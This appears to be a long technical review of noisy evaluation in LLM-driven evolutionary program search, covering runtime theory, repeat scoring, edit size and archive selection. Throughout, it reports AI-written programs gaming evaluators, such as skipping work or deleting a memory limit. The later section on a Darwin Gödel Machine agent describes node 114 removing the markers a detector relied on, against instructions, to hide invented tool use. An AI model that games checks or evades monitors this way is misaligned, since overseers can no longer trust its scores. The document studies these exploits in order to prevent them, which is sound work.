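The table lists the bounds. The constants hidden by *O* can be large.

| Algorithm | Task and noise | Evaluations or steps to reach the optimum |
|---|---|---|
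| (1+1) | OneMax, each bit misread with probability *q*/*n* | *O*(*n* log *n*) if *q* = *O*(1/*n*), superpolynomial if *q* grows faster than (log *n*)/*n* |
| (1+λ) or (1,λ), λ ≥ *C* ln *n* | The same, with *q* at most constant | *O*(*n* log *n* + *n*λ log log λ / log λ) |
| (1+λ), λ from 3.42 log *n* up to order *n* | LeadingOnes, one random bit misread with probability *p* ≤ 1/2 | *O*(*n*² *e*^(*O*(*pn*/λ))) |
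| (μ+1), μ polynomial in *n* | OneMax, Gaussian noise with variance σ² ≥ *n*³ | Superpolynomial, with high probability |
| Compact genetic algorithm, *K* growing faster than σ²√*n* log *n* | OneMax, Gaussian noise with any variance σ² | *O*(*K*σ²√*n* log(*Kn*)), with high probability |

*Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) presents a newer model that is closer to program search. It leaves out the task and describes only how scores change. A child's true score is its parent's plus a normal step with mean −δ and standard deviation 1, so most edits lower the score. The evaluator scores each program once, when it is created, with Gaussian noise.

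Without noise, a population of one appears to be best, because time spent on weaker parents is mostly wasted. Lengler and Ravi proved that for population sizes μ up to *e*^δ, progress per child falls roughly as (log μ)/μ. Their simulations closely follow (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/μ)/μ, so a population of 10 advances at 29% of the speed of a single program, and a population of 100 at 5%.

Noise reverses the advantage of small populations. In simulations with δ = 5, they slowed by several orders of magnitude when the noise had a standard deviation of 2, and the best population size was larger when the noise was stronger. Lengler and Ravi did not prove this result, and they ask whether the best size would persist in longer runs or is a passing effect.

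A simple calculation suggests why a single program does so badly. Suppose the current program's score is accurate and a child's score just matches it. Edits lower the true score by 5 points on average, so a better-than-average edit (variance 1) and favorable evaluator noise (variance 4) together made up those 5 points. On average, noise supplied 4 of them, so the child is truly 4 points worse than its parent. The next child must then match a score that is 4 points too high. In a larger population, one lucky child does not displace every better parent.

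### When the error never changes

In that model, an engine that scores each program once and stores the result turns transient noise into a permanent error, and many program searches work this way. Theorists call this frozen noise. Each string has one random error, drawn in advance, so scoring it again gives the same number.

Simple searches stall under even mild frozen noise, where a string gets the same error every time it is evaluated. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2022) added this kind of noise to OneMax in *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA*. Each time a local search accepts a new string, that string tends to have a larger error than the last, until no neighbour scores higher. In experiments with an error variance of 5, local search and the (1+1) algorithm started with half their bits correct and never got past 60%, which was worse than drawing strings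 at random. The compact genetic algorithm (cGA) found the optimum every time, because it almost never draws the same string twice, so frozen errors affect it in the same way as fresh ones.

Exploits are rarer than that, and they only raise scores. The closest theoretical model is probably in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024), where a small random fraction of strings gets a permanent bonus of random size. Once the (1+λ) algorithm reaches a string with a bonus, it can leave only for one that scores at least as high. Near the optimum, few bits are left to improve, so it finds a larger bonus sooner than a better string. It moves to ever larger bonuses, often losing correct bits on the way, and its runtime becomes superpolynomial when bonus sizes are Gaussian or exponentially distributed.

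The random sizes of the bonuses matter, because earlier work that Lengler and colleagues cite shows that if all bonuses are equal, the (1+λ) algorithm is slower than the (1,λ) algorithm by at most a factor of order *n* log *n*. The transaction-scheduling exploits resemble the harder case of unequal bonuses, since skipping more transactions gave a higher score.

The (1,λ) algorithm still needs only about *n* log *n* evaluations to get close to the optimum, because it loses the bonus whenever no child is an exact copy of the parent. The chance of that is about 0.63^λ, or 10% with 5 children, 1% with 10 and 0.01% with 20. So copies that protect a search from transient noise also preserve a frozen error. If one string in a thousand has a bonus, the proof requires fewer than about 15 children. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) similarly finds that, with enough children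 per parent, a larger population made up entirely of local optima almost always remains so in the next generation.

This protection mostly disappears when the error is an exploit. The models of frozen noise assume that a child's error is independent of its parent's, but the child of a program with an exploit usually inherits it. If each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the exploit, all ten children lose it only once in about 1,000 generations, and those that keep it win the selection. The compact algorithm would fail too. If one bit switched the exploit on, the algorithm would learn that bit like any other that raises the score.

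The warning about stored high scores does carry over. A search that never discards its record holder tends to collect larger errors. Transient noise can occasionally dislodge a record holder. Sudholt proved that on a landscape with many small peaks along a slope, noise lets a hill climber succeed where it would otherwise almost certainly get stuck. As in the toy model, this works only if the false peak is not much higher than its surroundings.

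### Splitting 10,000 scorings

The toy model can compare the options on one budget. It draws all candidates independently into a single pool, so a larger population and more candidates amount to the same thing. With *N* candidates scored *r* times each, and no exploit, the earlier formula for the winner's expected true score becomes

*s*² *m*(*N*) / √(*s*² + *e*²/*r*)

More candidates raise *m*(*N*), and more repeats shrink the noise term. The table uses *s* = *e* = 1. Its last two columns add an exploit with *p* = 0.001, *B* = 4 and a true score of 0. In the bottom row, the team scores 9,000 programs once, scores the top 100 ten more times, and picks the one with the highest average over those ten new scores.

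| Use of 10,000 scorings | Winner's true score, no exploit | At least one exploit appears | Exploit wins | Winner's true score, exploit possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 programs × 1 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 53% | 1.3 |
| 2,000 × 5 | 3.1 | 86% | 70% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 3.1 | 63% | 58% | 1.3 |
| 100 × 100 | 2.5 | 10% | 9% | 2.3 |
| 9,000 × 1, then top 100 × 10 | 3.6 | over 99.9% | 88% | 0.5 |

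When evaluator noise is the only source of error, a moderate number of repeats per program works better than very few or very many, and rescoring only the leading programs works better than any even split of the budget. This two-stage search examines almost as many programs as the largest population, but it reserves repeats for the leaders, where they can change which program is selected.

When an exploit is available, the ranking is almost reversed. The two-stage search is the worst of the five because it generates about nine copies of the exploit and then measures them accurately. The larger pool in 10,000 × 1 contains more exploits than the pool in 1,000 × 10, but its noisier scores let programs that don't use the exploit outscore them more often. These effects nearly cancel, so the two searches perform about equally well.

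That balance depends on the exploit's score being modest. With *B* = 8, an exploit wins almost every time one appears, so a smaller population is clearly safer, but the repeats add almost nothing to that safety.

### Choosing the number of repeats

For a search limited mainly by transient noise, the formula gives a simple rule. Adding repeats pays until the noise variance left in each average, *e*²/*r*, is about a fifth of the variance in true scores. For a pool of one or two thousand candidates, that means

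*r* ≈ 5*e*²/*s*²

The factor is closer to 2.5 for a pool of 100 and to 7 for a pool of 10,000. With a budget of 10,000 scorings, scoring each candidate once is best if *e* is less than about half of *s*. Hu and Tang's GEPA runs showed a similar trade-off between test set size and the amount of search.

Repeats don't reduce the variance from luck with the test items, so it should be added to *s*² in this rule. The variances in the diagnostic example are 4 for transient noise, 9 for true scores and 4 for item luck. With these values, the rule gives 5 × 4/13, or about 1.5, so one or two scorings are enough. Using more of the budget for new test items would help more than a third scoring.

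The rule assumes that only scoring uses up the budget, but generating a program with a language model can use far more of it than scoring does. If writing a program uses as much of the budget as ten scorings, the same budget covers 909 programs scored once or 500 scored ten times. With *s* = *e* = 1, the winner's expected true score is 2.3 in the first case and 2.9 in the second. Repeats therefore become more worthwhile as writing a program uses more of the budget relative to scoring it.

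It also assumes that candidates are independent and their scores equally noisy, and it treats edit size as fixed, although larger edits can make real differences easier to detect. Anyone running a search that edits one program at a time should instead check that its comparisons are right more often than its edits are harmful. If the budget is too small for enough repeats to achieve that, Lengler and Ravi's simulations suggest keeping more parents.

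All of these rules assume that the team has repaired the evaluator. A team that can't inspect its evaluator is safer with a small pool, but it gives up a lot of true score. In the toy model, scoring 100 programs 100 times each gives an average true score of 2.3 with the exploit still available, while repairing the evaluator and using the two-stage search gives 3.6.

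## Choosing how bold the edits may be

The budget rules in the previous section are for a fixed spread of true scores, *s*, but a team can change that spread. Bolder edits produce programs whose true scores differ more, so the same evaluator noise hides less of the difference. Bolder edits also produce more programs that exploit the evaluator. The balance between these effects depends partly on how a team makes its edits bolder, because a model can write more unusual code without being allowed to change more of the file.

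### Three settings that affect edit size

Edit scope determines which lines the model may change and whether it replies with a diff or a complete file. Sampling temperature determines how often the model picks a less likely next token. Different models can also make very different edits from the same prompt.

These settings don't change together. In the cache-compression searches, Poudel and colleagues started from a rule that ranked tokens by five of the 17 signals documented in the interface. They ran five searches of 500 iterations each, at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.2. No program in these searches used the three signals that make up the team's best rule. The higher temperatures seem to have produced more variants of the same idea rather than new ideas.

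Changing the model can have a larger effect. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three search engines to ten problems in computer systems research. GPT-5's programs averaged 461 lines and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 289. On a network-simulation task, GPT-5's longer programs had memory bugs that Gemini's lacked. In the transaction-scheduling audits by Oved and colleagues, changing the model was enough to remove the exploit from the winning programs.

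Since none of these settings is itself the mutation strength, a team should log how far each child departs from its parent. Counting changed lines is easy but can mislead, as the deletion of `[-k:]` showed. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured differences in behaviour instead. They gave programs that pack items into bins the same set of made-up situations and compared the priorities each program assigned. On a measure like this, deleting those five characters would count as a large change.

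### Why larger differences help under noise

In the toy model with noise *e* = 1, doubling *s* from 1 to 2 raises *h*², the share of score variance that comes from real differences, from 0.5 to 0.8. It also raises the expected true score of the best-scoring of 1,000 honest programs from 2.3 to 5.8. Bolder edits can also reduce the need for repeated scoring. Under the rule *r* ≈ 5*e*²/*s*², each program needs five scorings when *s* = 1 and about one when *s* = 2.

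A loop that edits one incumbent benefits in a similar way. In the earlier example, edits lowered the score by 2 points on average, with *s* = 2 and *e* = 4, and the best rule accepted only measured gains above 8 points. With *s* = 4, the threshold falls to 2 points. Even if the average harm also doubles, the threshold is 4 points, still below the original 8.

These gains shrink if bold edits are worse on average, as they usually are. With 1,000 candidates, doubling *s* still helps if it lowers the average true score by less than 3.5 points. With four candidates, the limit is 1.1 points. Bold edits are therefore much better suited to a search that generates many children before it selects than to a loop with only a few children per step.

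The best evidence that larger steps can overcome noise comes from evolution strategies, algorithms that improve a list of numbers by adding random amounts to them. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, used one to train language models. At each step the algorithm made 30 copies of the model, added random amounts to each copy's weights and scored the copies. It then moved the original model's weights by an average of the 30 random changes, in which each change counted according to how far its copy scored above or below the mean score.

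On a Sudoku task, all 30 modified copies often scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Changes a quarter or a tenth as large produced more copies that beat the original, but training progressed much more slowly. The small changes made so little real difference that irregularities in the score hid it. Very large changes also failed, because a copy's score was then a poor guide to which direction was good.

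Dailey and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If the score rises steadily in one direction, the algorithm's expected movement in that direction is proportional to

*s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the spread of true scores that the random changes create. This is the square root of *h*², so doubling *s* from 1 to 2 at *e* = 1 raises it from 0.71 to 0.89. When the model also includes curvature, meaning that the score bends downward away from the original, there is a best size for the random changes. That size grows with the square root of the noise, so an evaluator that is four times as noisy calls for changes twice as large.

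The evolution strategy tries large changes but then makes a much smaller move, so it never has to keep any of the damaged copies. Program search lacks this advantage because it keeps the edited program itself, including any harm the edit did.

### Genetic repair

Averaging removes much of that harm in an evolution strategy. Beyer and Schwefel (2002) describe this effect, which Beyer had named genetic repair, in *Evolution Strategies*. They split each random change into a useful part, which points towards the optimum, and a harmful part at right angles to it. Selection favours changes with large useful parts, so these parts survive when the algorithm averages the best candidates. The harmful parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. Averaging μ candidates can shorten the harmful part by a factor of up to √μ, which lets the algorithm take larger steps.

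A search can make progress even when a typical child is much worse than its parent. Omeradzic and Beyer (2024), in *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes*, studied a noise-free problem in which the score depends only on the distance to the optimum. Suppose each candidate is a list of 100 numbers and the algorithm averages the best 100 of 200 children. With a step size close to the best one, a typical child lands more than twice as far from the optimum as the parent, but according to their formula, the average of the selected children is about 7% closer than the parent.

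Mutation steps have a maximum useful size. In one approximation, this maximum doubles when the algorithm averages four times as many parents, provided it selects the same share of the children. The maximum also shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the optimum, so a step that works early will be too large later. Beyer and Schwefel show a one-parent search with a fixed step size that improves for a while and then almost stops improving.

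Nobody can average two source files this way. Beyer and Schwefel called the design of such operators for combinatorial problems "still a challenge", since the designer has to define similarity for each problem and ensure that the combined candidate works. The nearest equivalent in program search may be to show the model several high-scoring programs and ask it to keep what they have in common. That might remove an accidental flaw that only one of them has.

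Genetic repair would not remove a popular exploit, because it preserves whatever the selected candidates share. If nine of ten parents skip transactions, it preserves that behavior. The argument from evolution strategies for bold edits therefore applies only to transient noise and unrelated damage, since genetic repair does not protect against persistent error.

### When bold edits find more exploits

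A bold edit can change parts of a program that a small edit would leave alone, including parts that prevent it from exploiting the evaluator. Suppose bolder edits raise the probability that a proposal is an exploit, *p*, from 0.0001 to 0.001. In a search of 1,000 candidates, the chance of at least one exploit then rises from 10% to 63%.

Bold edits also raise the best score among candidates without an exploit, so whether the exploit wins depends on how high it scores. The table uses the toy model with 1,000 candidates, *e* = 1 and an exploit whose true score is 0. Each cell gives the chance that an exploit wins, followed by the winner's average true score.

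| Edits | Exploit scores *B* = 4 | *B* = 8 | *B* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: *s* = 1, *p* = 0.0001 | 3%, 2.2 | 10%, 2.1 | 10%, 2.1 |
| Bold: *s* = 2, *p* = 0.001 | under 1%, 5.8 | 51%, 2.9 | 63%, 2.1 |
| Bold, with exploits still rare: *s* = 2, *p* = 0.0001 | under 1%, 5.8 | 7%, 5.4 | 10%, 5.2 |

Against a modest exploit, bold edits are both better and safer. The best honest program measures about 7.2, which an exploit at 4 hardly ever reaches. Against an exploit at 12, bold edits give about the same average true score as small edits, but that average mixes good programs with exploits, and nearly two searches in three return an exploit. A team that would lose a lot by deploying an exploit should therefore prefer small edits in this case.

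The bottom row is the best target because it keeps the larger spread of honest scores and prevents the rise in *p*. How close a team can get to it depends on whether the exploits it sees come from bold ideas or from the model's access to code it had no reason to change.

### Full-file rewrites in the Berkeley-led study

Cheng and colleagues report that full-file rewrites produced more frequent and subtler evaluator exploits than diffs did, and they give two examples.

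The first comes from Prism, a task about placing language models on GPUs with limited memory. When OpenEvolve allowed full rewrites, the model deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. In the second, Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds paths for a data transfer. With full rewrites, it produced a program that left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

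Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with diffs and moving to full rewrites only when a search needs greater structural variety. They compare a limit on the number of changed lines to the penalties that keep a model from changing too much in one step of reinforcement learning. They also advise cutting the file down to the code the search needs before allowing full rewrites.

The advice is sensible, but the study doesn't report how often exploits occurred under either kind of edit. We therefore can't tell how much full rewrites raised the rate, or whether the two sets of runs were otherwise alike. The exploits given as examples, deleting one variable and skipping part of the data, are also small changes. The full rewrite made a difference by allowing edits to the lines that enforced the rules.

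A third exploit in the study needed no such access. The task was to spread the parts of a model, called experts, across GPUs, and a program balanced them very well by giving 97% of them zero weight. A diff inside the permitted function could presumably have done the same. The team fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

### The missing slice and the temperature sweep

The `[-k:]` deletion that Poudel and colleagues found was an even smaller edit, and it let a program keep every token. The two shorter runs won by programs with this deletion belonged to a set of four 500-iteration runs that varied the search settings, so the set may look like an experiment on boldness. The last column gives each winner's score after the team restored the slice where it was missing.

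| Run | Temperature | Population limit | Islands | Exploit won? | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 400 | 9 | No | 28.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 400 | 9 | Yes, with 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 400 | 9 | No | 20.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 600 | 12 | Yes, with 95.6 | 27.0 |

The first three runs differ only in temperature, with one run at each setting. If temperature had no effect, a single exploit among the three would be equally likely to appear in any of them. The fourth run changed the temperature, population limit, number of islands and migration settings together, so its exploit isn't evidence about the effect of any one of them. The runs show that the loophole was easy to find under several settings, but they provide almost no evidence about which settings made it easier to find.

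The corrected scores are no better a guide. A program that keeps every token gets the same score however badly it ranks them. Once such a program took over, selection probably stopped improving the ranking rule, and later edits could damage it without lowering the score. The drop from 95.6 to 27.0 therefore measures how well one winning program happened to rank tokens, rather than the quality of the best rule the run had found that didn't exploit the score.

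The run of 1,500 iterations is clearer evidence that a low temperature may not prevent the exploit in a long search. The team had lowered the temperature to 0.5, yet the model still removed the slice, this time from code outside the editable region. Earlier in the run, another edit outside the region had cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5.

### Larger search spaces in program repair

Researchers in automated program repair faced a version of this problem before language models wrote the patches. Their systems generated changes to a faulty program until one passed the test suite. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) varied the search space, or set of possible changes, of two such systems, SPR and Prophet. A search space usually held no more than one correct patch per bug, and incorrect patches that passed every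 test were typically orders of magnitude more common.

Allowing more kinds of change added correct patches for more bugs to the search space, but the systems sometimes found fewer of them. The larger spaces took longer to test, and they contained more incorrect patches that passed the tests and ended the search before a correct patch was found.

The earlier pass-or-fail example shows the same effect. When honest successes were four times as common as exploits (*h* = 0.004, *p* = 0.001), the first program to pass was an exploit 20% of the time. If a wider search space doubles *h* but multiplies *p* by ten, the search finds a passing program sooner, but that program is an exploit 56% of the time.

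Later repair research suggests that a larger search space can also work if the system has extra information about which patches are correct. The system in *Context-Aware Patch Generation for Better Automated Program Repair* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) made finer-grained changes, which enlarged the space, but ranked the patches by how well they fitted the surrounding code. This ranking placed correct patches ahead of almost 99% of the incorrect ones that passed the tests.

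This history is only a rough guide to current systems. SPR and Prophet tried fixed kinds of change, whereas a language model proposes edits that already look plausible. That should raise *h*, though a capable model may also be better at finding exploits. It still seems true that a team should not widen the search space while the test suite is its only evidence of correctness.

### Local refinement and novelty

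In the broadest comparison so far, bold edits did not appear to be the main source of progress, which weakens the case for accepting their risk. Zhang and colleagues ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing, equation fitting and bin packing, for 30 generations per run.

How often a model improved on the best score so far predicted its final score, but the novelty of its proposals did not. The strongest optimizers made frequent small gains and gradually concentrated their proposals in one region. The weaker ones kept jumping between distant regions and made occasional large gains followed by long plateaus.

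Among models with similar ability to solve the task in one attempt, each standard deviation increase in the distance between parents and children went with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in the final score. This association almost vanished once the analysis included the refinement rate, the share of valid children that scored higher than their parents. Large edits therefore seem to hurt mainly because they succeed less often, so a model that can make them reliably should not suffer from them.

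Within a generation, greater novelty was associated with more new best scores, but only when the proposals as a whole stayed close together. Making a bold change to a good program therefore seems more useful than writing a bold program from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They replaced some of one model's proposals with those of a weaker refiner that had similar ability on a single attempt. On route planning and bin packing, the results got steadily worse as the replaced share grew. They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1.3 for two models. On route planning, the temperatures that gave more refinements also gave better final scores, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92. The correlations on equation fitting were weaker and could have been due to chance.

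The study's findings may not hold for current models, which can rewrite far more code without breaking it than the mostly 2024 models it tested. More importantly, the study measured only the score that the search selected on, so a scheduler that skips ten more transactions than its parent would count as a successful refinement. Small edits are good at raising that score, even when they do it by extending an exploit.

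A search can also fail to cross from one family of solutions to another. Poudel and colleagues ran one more search, starting from a rule that used a single signal. After 500 iterations, its best program scored 6.2, far below the 45 points needed to reach the second stage of evaluation. Local refinement isn't enough when a search starts in the wrong place, so some source of bolder changes is still necessary.

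### Boldness without permission to edit protected code

Much of the evidence against bold edits is evidence against letting the model change protected code, which is a separate choice. A tiny edit can remove a memory limit, and an edit that stays within the function the model is allowed to change can replace an entire algorithm.

Restricting what the model may edit may even help a search explore. After the runs that stayed with the original signals, Poudel and colleagues wrote a new starting program that limited edits to the scoring expression and named the richer signals there as required inputs. One run of 500 iterations then reached 90.1, compared with 73.4 for an earlier run of the same length at the same compression, and its best rule used a signal that earlier runs had ignored. The smaller editable region may not explain the improvement, because the new program also gave the model better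 information about what it could use and there was only one run, but it did not stop the search from finding something new.

Requiring edits to be diffs does not by itself keep them inside the editable region. Cheng and colleagues say diffs could not have changed the memory limit in Prism, because the limit could sit outside that region. But the version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used did not enforce the region. They propose a fix of about ten lines that rejects any diff whose target lies outside it, and a sentence in the prompt to tell the model about the rule.

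In a more robust method, which works for both diffs and full rewrites, the engine takes only the text between the markers from each child and inserts it into a clean copy of the original file. Changes the model made outside the markers then have no effect. The evaluator should also run in a separate process and receive only the program's output, because code between the markers can otherwise alter shared objects while it runs. For example, the AlphaEvolve program that changed the meaning of a list's length needed no access to the evaluator's source code.

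None of this stops a program from exploiting a loophole from inside its own function. Skipping transactions and giving experts zero weight are ordinary outputs that the evaluator failed to reject. Protecting code lowers *p* by removing one class of exploits, but catching the rest still requires checks on the output.

### Widening the edits in stages

A team can start with narrow edits and widen them only when the search stops making real progress. The steps below start with changes that add variety without expanding what the edits are allowed to do.

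1. Lock the protected code and test the lock. Before the search begins, someone should submit a few deliberately bad children, such as one that edits a line outside the markers, one that returns too many items and one that skips part of the work. The engine or the evaluator should reject all of them. Poudel and colleagues treat such outputs as invalid instead of giving them a low score, so they never enter the archive.

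2. Run with diffs inside the editable region, at the model's usual temperature. The log should record changed lines, distance in behaviour, and the share of children that still beat their parents after fresh scorings. These figures are the baseline for later stages.

3. When progress stops, change the starting programs or the hints. Cheng and colleagues found that searches which all started from the same strong program stalled at 0.74 on a database task, while a mixture of different starting programs led to 0.7755. On Cloudcast, progress stopped after eight iterations with a general prompt. A hint about routes that share links then raised the score by 48%. A hint can also narrow a search too early, as happened when the team suggested batching in transaction scheduling, so it is better to hold hints back until the plateau.

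4. Allow the model to rewrite the whole editable region, still without touching anything outside it. More of these programs will crash or time out, and some deserve a second attempt. In one case, a program that had exceeded a 600-second limit became the best of its run after a repair that cut its time to 2.6 seconds. A cap on program length makes it harder to hide a table of memorized answers and easier for a person to read the winner.

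5. Open further functions one at a time, and only where someone can explain why the task needs them. Each new function calls for new output checks, because code that used to guarantee some property may no longer do so. A separate run is the safest place to try this, since an exploit found there can't enter the main archive.

Temperature does not have its own stage because there is little evidence about it. A team that wants to try a higher temperature should change nothing else at the same time.

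At each stage, the team should estimate *s* and *p* again from randomly chosen proposals. If *s* has grown and automatic checks catch no more exploits than before, the wider edits are probably worth keeping. If *s* has barely changed, the wider edits add risk for little benefit. To count exploits, the team should use scripts to test every child for the known flaws and have a person read the new high scorers.

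Progress with bolder edits is also a reason to make the edits smaller again. A classic rule from evolution strategies enlarges the steps when more than about a fifth of mutations succeed and shrinks them when fewer do. With a noisy evaluator, an edit that changes nothing scores higher than its parent about half the time, so the raw success rate would lead the team to keep enlarging its edits. Counting only successes that hold up when scored again avoids this. Once a bold edit has produced a better program and someone has checked that it does the task, small edits are usually a more efficient way to improve it.

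## Deciding what the archive keeps and who may become a parent

Each child starts from a parent drawn from the archive and departs from it by an amount that depends on the size of the edit. An exploit that never enters the archive wastes one proposal, but one that does enter can serve as a parent or a prompt example hundreds of times. Because a program can stay in the archive without being eligible as a parent, a team can set the rule for keeping programs separately from the rule for selecting parents.

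### An exploit's share of the parent draws

The table uses an example archive of ten programs with scores between 0 and 1. Nine are honest and score 0.5, and one is an exploit that scores 0.9. The middle column gives the chance that the next parent is the exploit. The last column covers the case where the exploit has had four children that inherited its trick and its score, no honest program has had any, and the archive has kept every program.

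| Rule for drawing a parent | One exploit among 10 programs | Five exploits among 14 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Every program equally likely | 10% | 36% |
| Softmax on 0.7 × score | 13% | 42% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's rule | 18% | 48% |
| Best of three programs picked at random | 30% | 77% |
| Always the top scorer | 100% | 100% |

The softmax row uses the weighting from the cache-compression searches and assumes that all programs are equally recent. Softmax is very sensitive to the scale of the scores. If the evaluator scores the same programs from 0 to 100, the exploit's weight is *e*²⁸ times that of an honest program instead of 1.3 times, and the search selects almost no other parent. Anyone who copies a published softmax setting should check which score scale it was meant for.

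The third rule comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A program with score α and *n* working children gets the weight

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The second factor favours programs that have had few children, but this does little to stop an exploit that children inherit. Once the original exploit has had four children, it gets only 2% of the draws. Its children, however, start with no children of their own, so the family as a whole gets 48%.

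The same rule bars any program with a perfect score from becoming a parent. This happens to stop an exploit that reaches the maximum score, but one that scores just below it gets nearly the highest weight.

How fast a trick takes over depends mostly on how strongly the rule favours high scores. Suppose that the archive keeps every program, that children always inherit the trick from an exploit and never acquire it otherwise, and that the search is *w* times as likely to draw a given exploit as a given honest program. Starting from one exploit and nine honest programs, and ignoring chance, there are about (*H*/9)^*w* exploits by the time there are *H* honest programs. The two groups are equal when

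*H* = 9^(*w*/(*w* − 1))

With *w* = 2, exploits make up half the archive once it holds about 160 programs. With *w* = 1.32, as in the softmax row, they don't reach half until it holds about 16,000, more than most searches generate. If the search draws every program with equal probability, the exploits' share stays at 10% on average, but in about 8% of runs it eventually settles above 25% by chance.

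### Why weak programs are worth keeping as parents

Choosing only top scorers as parents is the riskiest rule in the table, and also seems a poor way to find good programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit a code repository. In each iteration, agents drawn from the archive rewrite their own code, and the new versions attempt a set of benchmark tasks. Every version that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score.

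After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The best agent reached 39.7% when the search always chose the top scorer as parent, and 23.0% when it always continued from the latest working version. The 50% agent's ancestors include two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A search that chose only top scorers as parents would probably have passed them over.

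The comparison appears to rest on one run per rule, since each full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Results on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, give some idea of the noise. The full system scored 38.0% there and the top-scorer rule 30.0%, and three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The difference is therefore probably real, though luck inflates the scores. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on all of Polyglot, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

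*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that used the same kind of archive for tasks that included reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It made little or no progress without the archive, which further supports using one. Its agents could rewrite the procedure that produces new agents, but in the main experiments they could not change how the search chose parents. This restriction seems sensible, because an agent that can change how parents are chosen can favour its own descendants.

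### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to search for an agent that would stop its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from inventing tool use. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and its output, such as a list of passing tests, as ordinary text without running anything.

The team scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. A task earned up to one point if its log showed no invented tool use. It could earn up to one more for using real tools in every call to the model, but only if it met the first condition, so an agent's average score ranged from 0 to 2. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that the model had imitated a tool call.

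Two agents stood out after 150 iterations. Node 96 scored 1.67 without exploiting the score. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the model's text. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its final edit replaced the markers with a structured record of each call, against instructions not to change them. With the markers gone, the detector could no longer find invented tool use, even if the model continued to produce it.

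The edit looks like ordinary tidying. A code comment describes it as replacing text markers with a structured format, and a reviewer who did not know how the detector worked could easily approve it. The scores would not have raised much suspicion either, because the exploit beat the honest agent by only one point on one of the three tasks. The honest agent averaged 1.67, with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third.

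The team hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, but node 114 still got around them. They report that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see these functions, but they give no rates, so we can't tell how much hiding helps. Node 114 only needed access to the markers, which its own code wrote. Writing them from protected code outside the agent would have prevented this exploit.

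In the main SWE-bench and Polyglot runs, the team read logs and code changes and found no sign of memorized answers, even though the model that suggested improvements had seen the private SWE-bench tests. The Harmony Harness researchers ran the same system on security tasks and did find children with hard-coded patterns. In an archive that keeps nearly everything, such children can become parents, just as stepping stones can.

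### One lucky program in every cell

A MAP-Elites grid spreads the parent draws over many categories, but each cell keeps only its highest-scoring program. If 1,000 honest programs fall evenly into 100 cells, each cell keeps the best of ten. With *s* = *e* = 1, the winner's curse formula gives an average overstatement of 1.1 for these programs, compared with 2.3 for the best of all 1,000. This smaller error affects every parent, because all parents are drawn from these cells.

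Noise can also put a program in the wrong cell. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) evolved controllers for groups of simulated drones. They sorted the controllers into a grid of 10,000 cells by how well the drones explored an area, maintained a radio network and located a transmitter. They calculated each controller's score directly from its settings, so the score had no noise and only the three behaviours varied between simulations.

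A search that simulated each controller once filled 2,937 cells. The team then simulated the stored controllers 20 times each and sorted them again, which left 823 filled cells, or 28%.

| Simulations per controller during the search | Cells filled by the search | Cells filled after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 823 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 857 |
| 10 | 1,841 | 859 |

Running five times as many simulations per controller during the search made the reported count more accurate but added only 34 surviving cells. That increase could easily be chance, since the sizes of eight separate five-simulation grids had a standard deviation of 101. The count also doesn't show whether the repeats put better controllers in those cells.

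Engebraaten and colleagues suspect that MAP-Elites favours controllers with variable behaviour, because these occasionally land in a hard-to-reach cell and then stay there. Program search can avoid this problem by using cells based on properties of the source code, such as program length, which don't change between runs. Running time or memory use may put the same program in a different cell on each run.

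### Rescoring the archive, deep grids and strict entry tests

When both scores and categories are noisy, an ordinary grid can have most of its programs in the wrong cells. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added noise to both on three tasks, and fewer than 20% of the programs that ordinary MAP-Elites kept were in the right cell.

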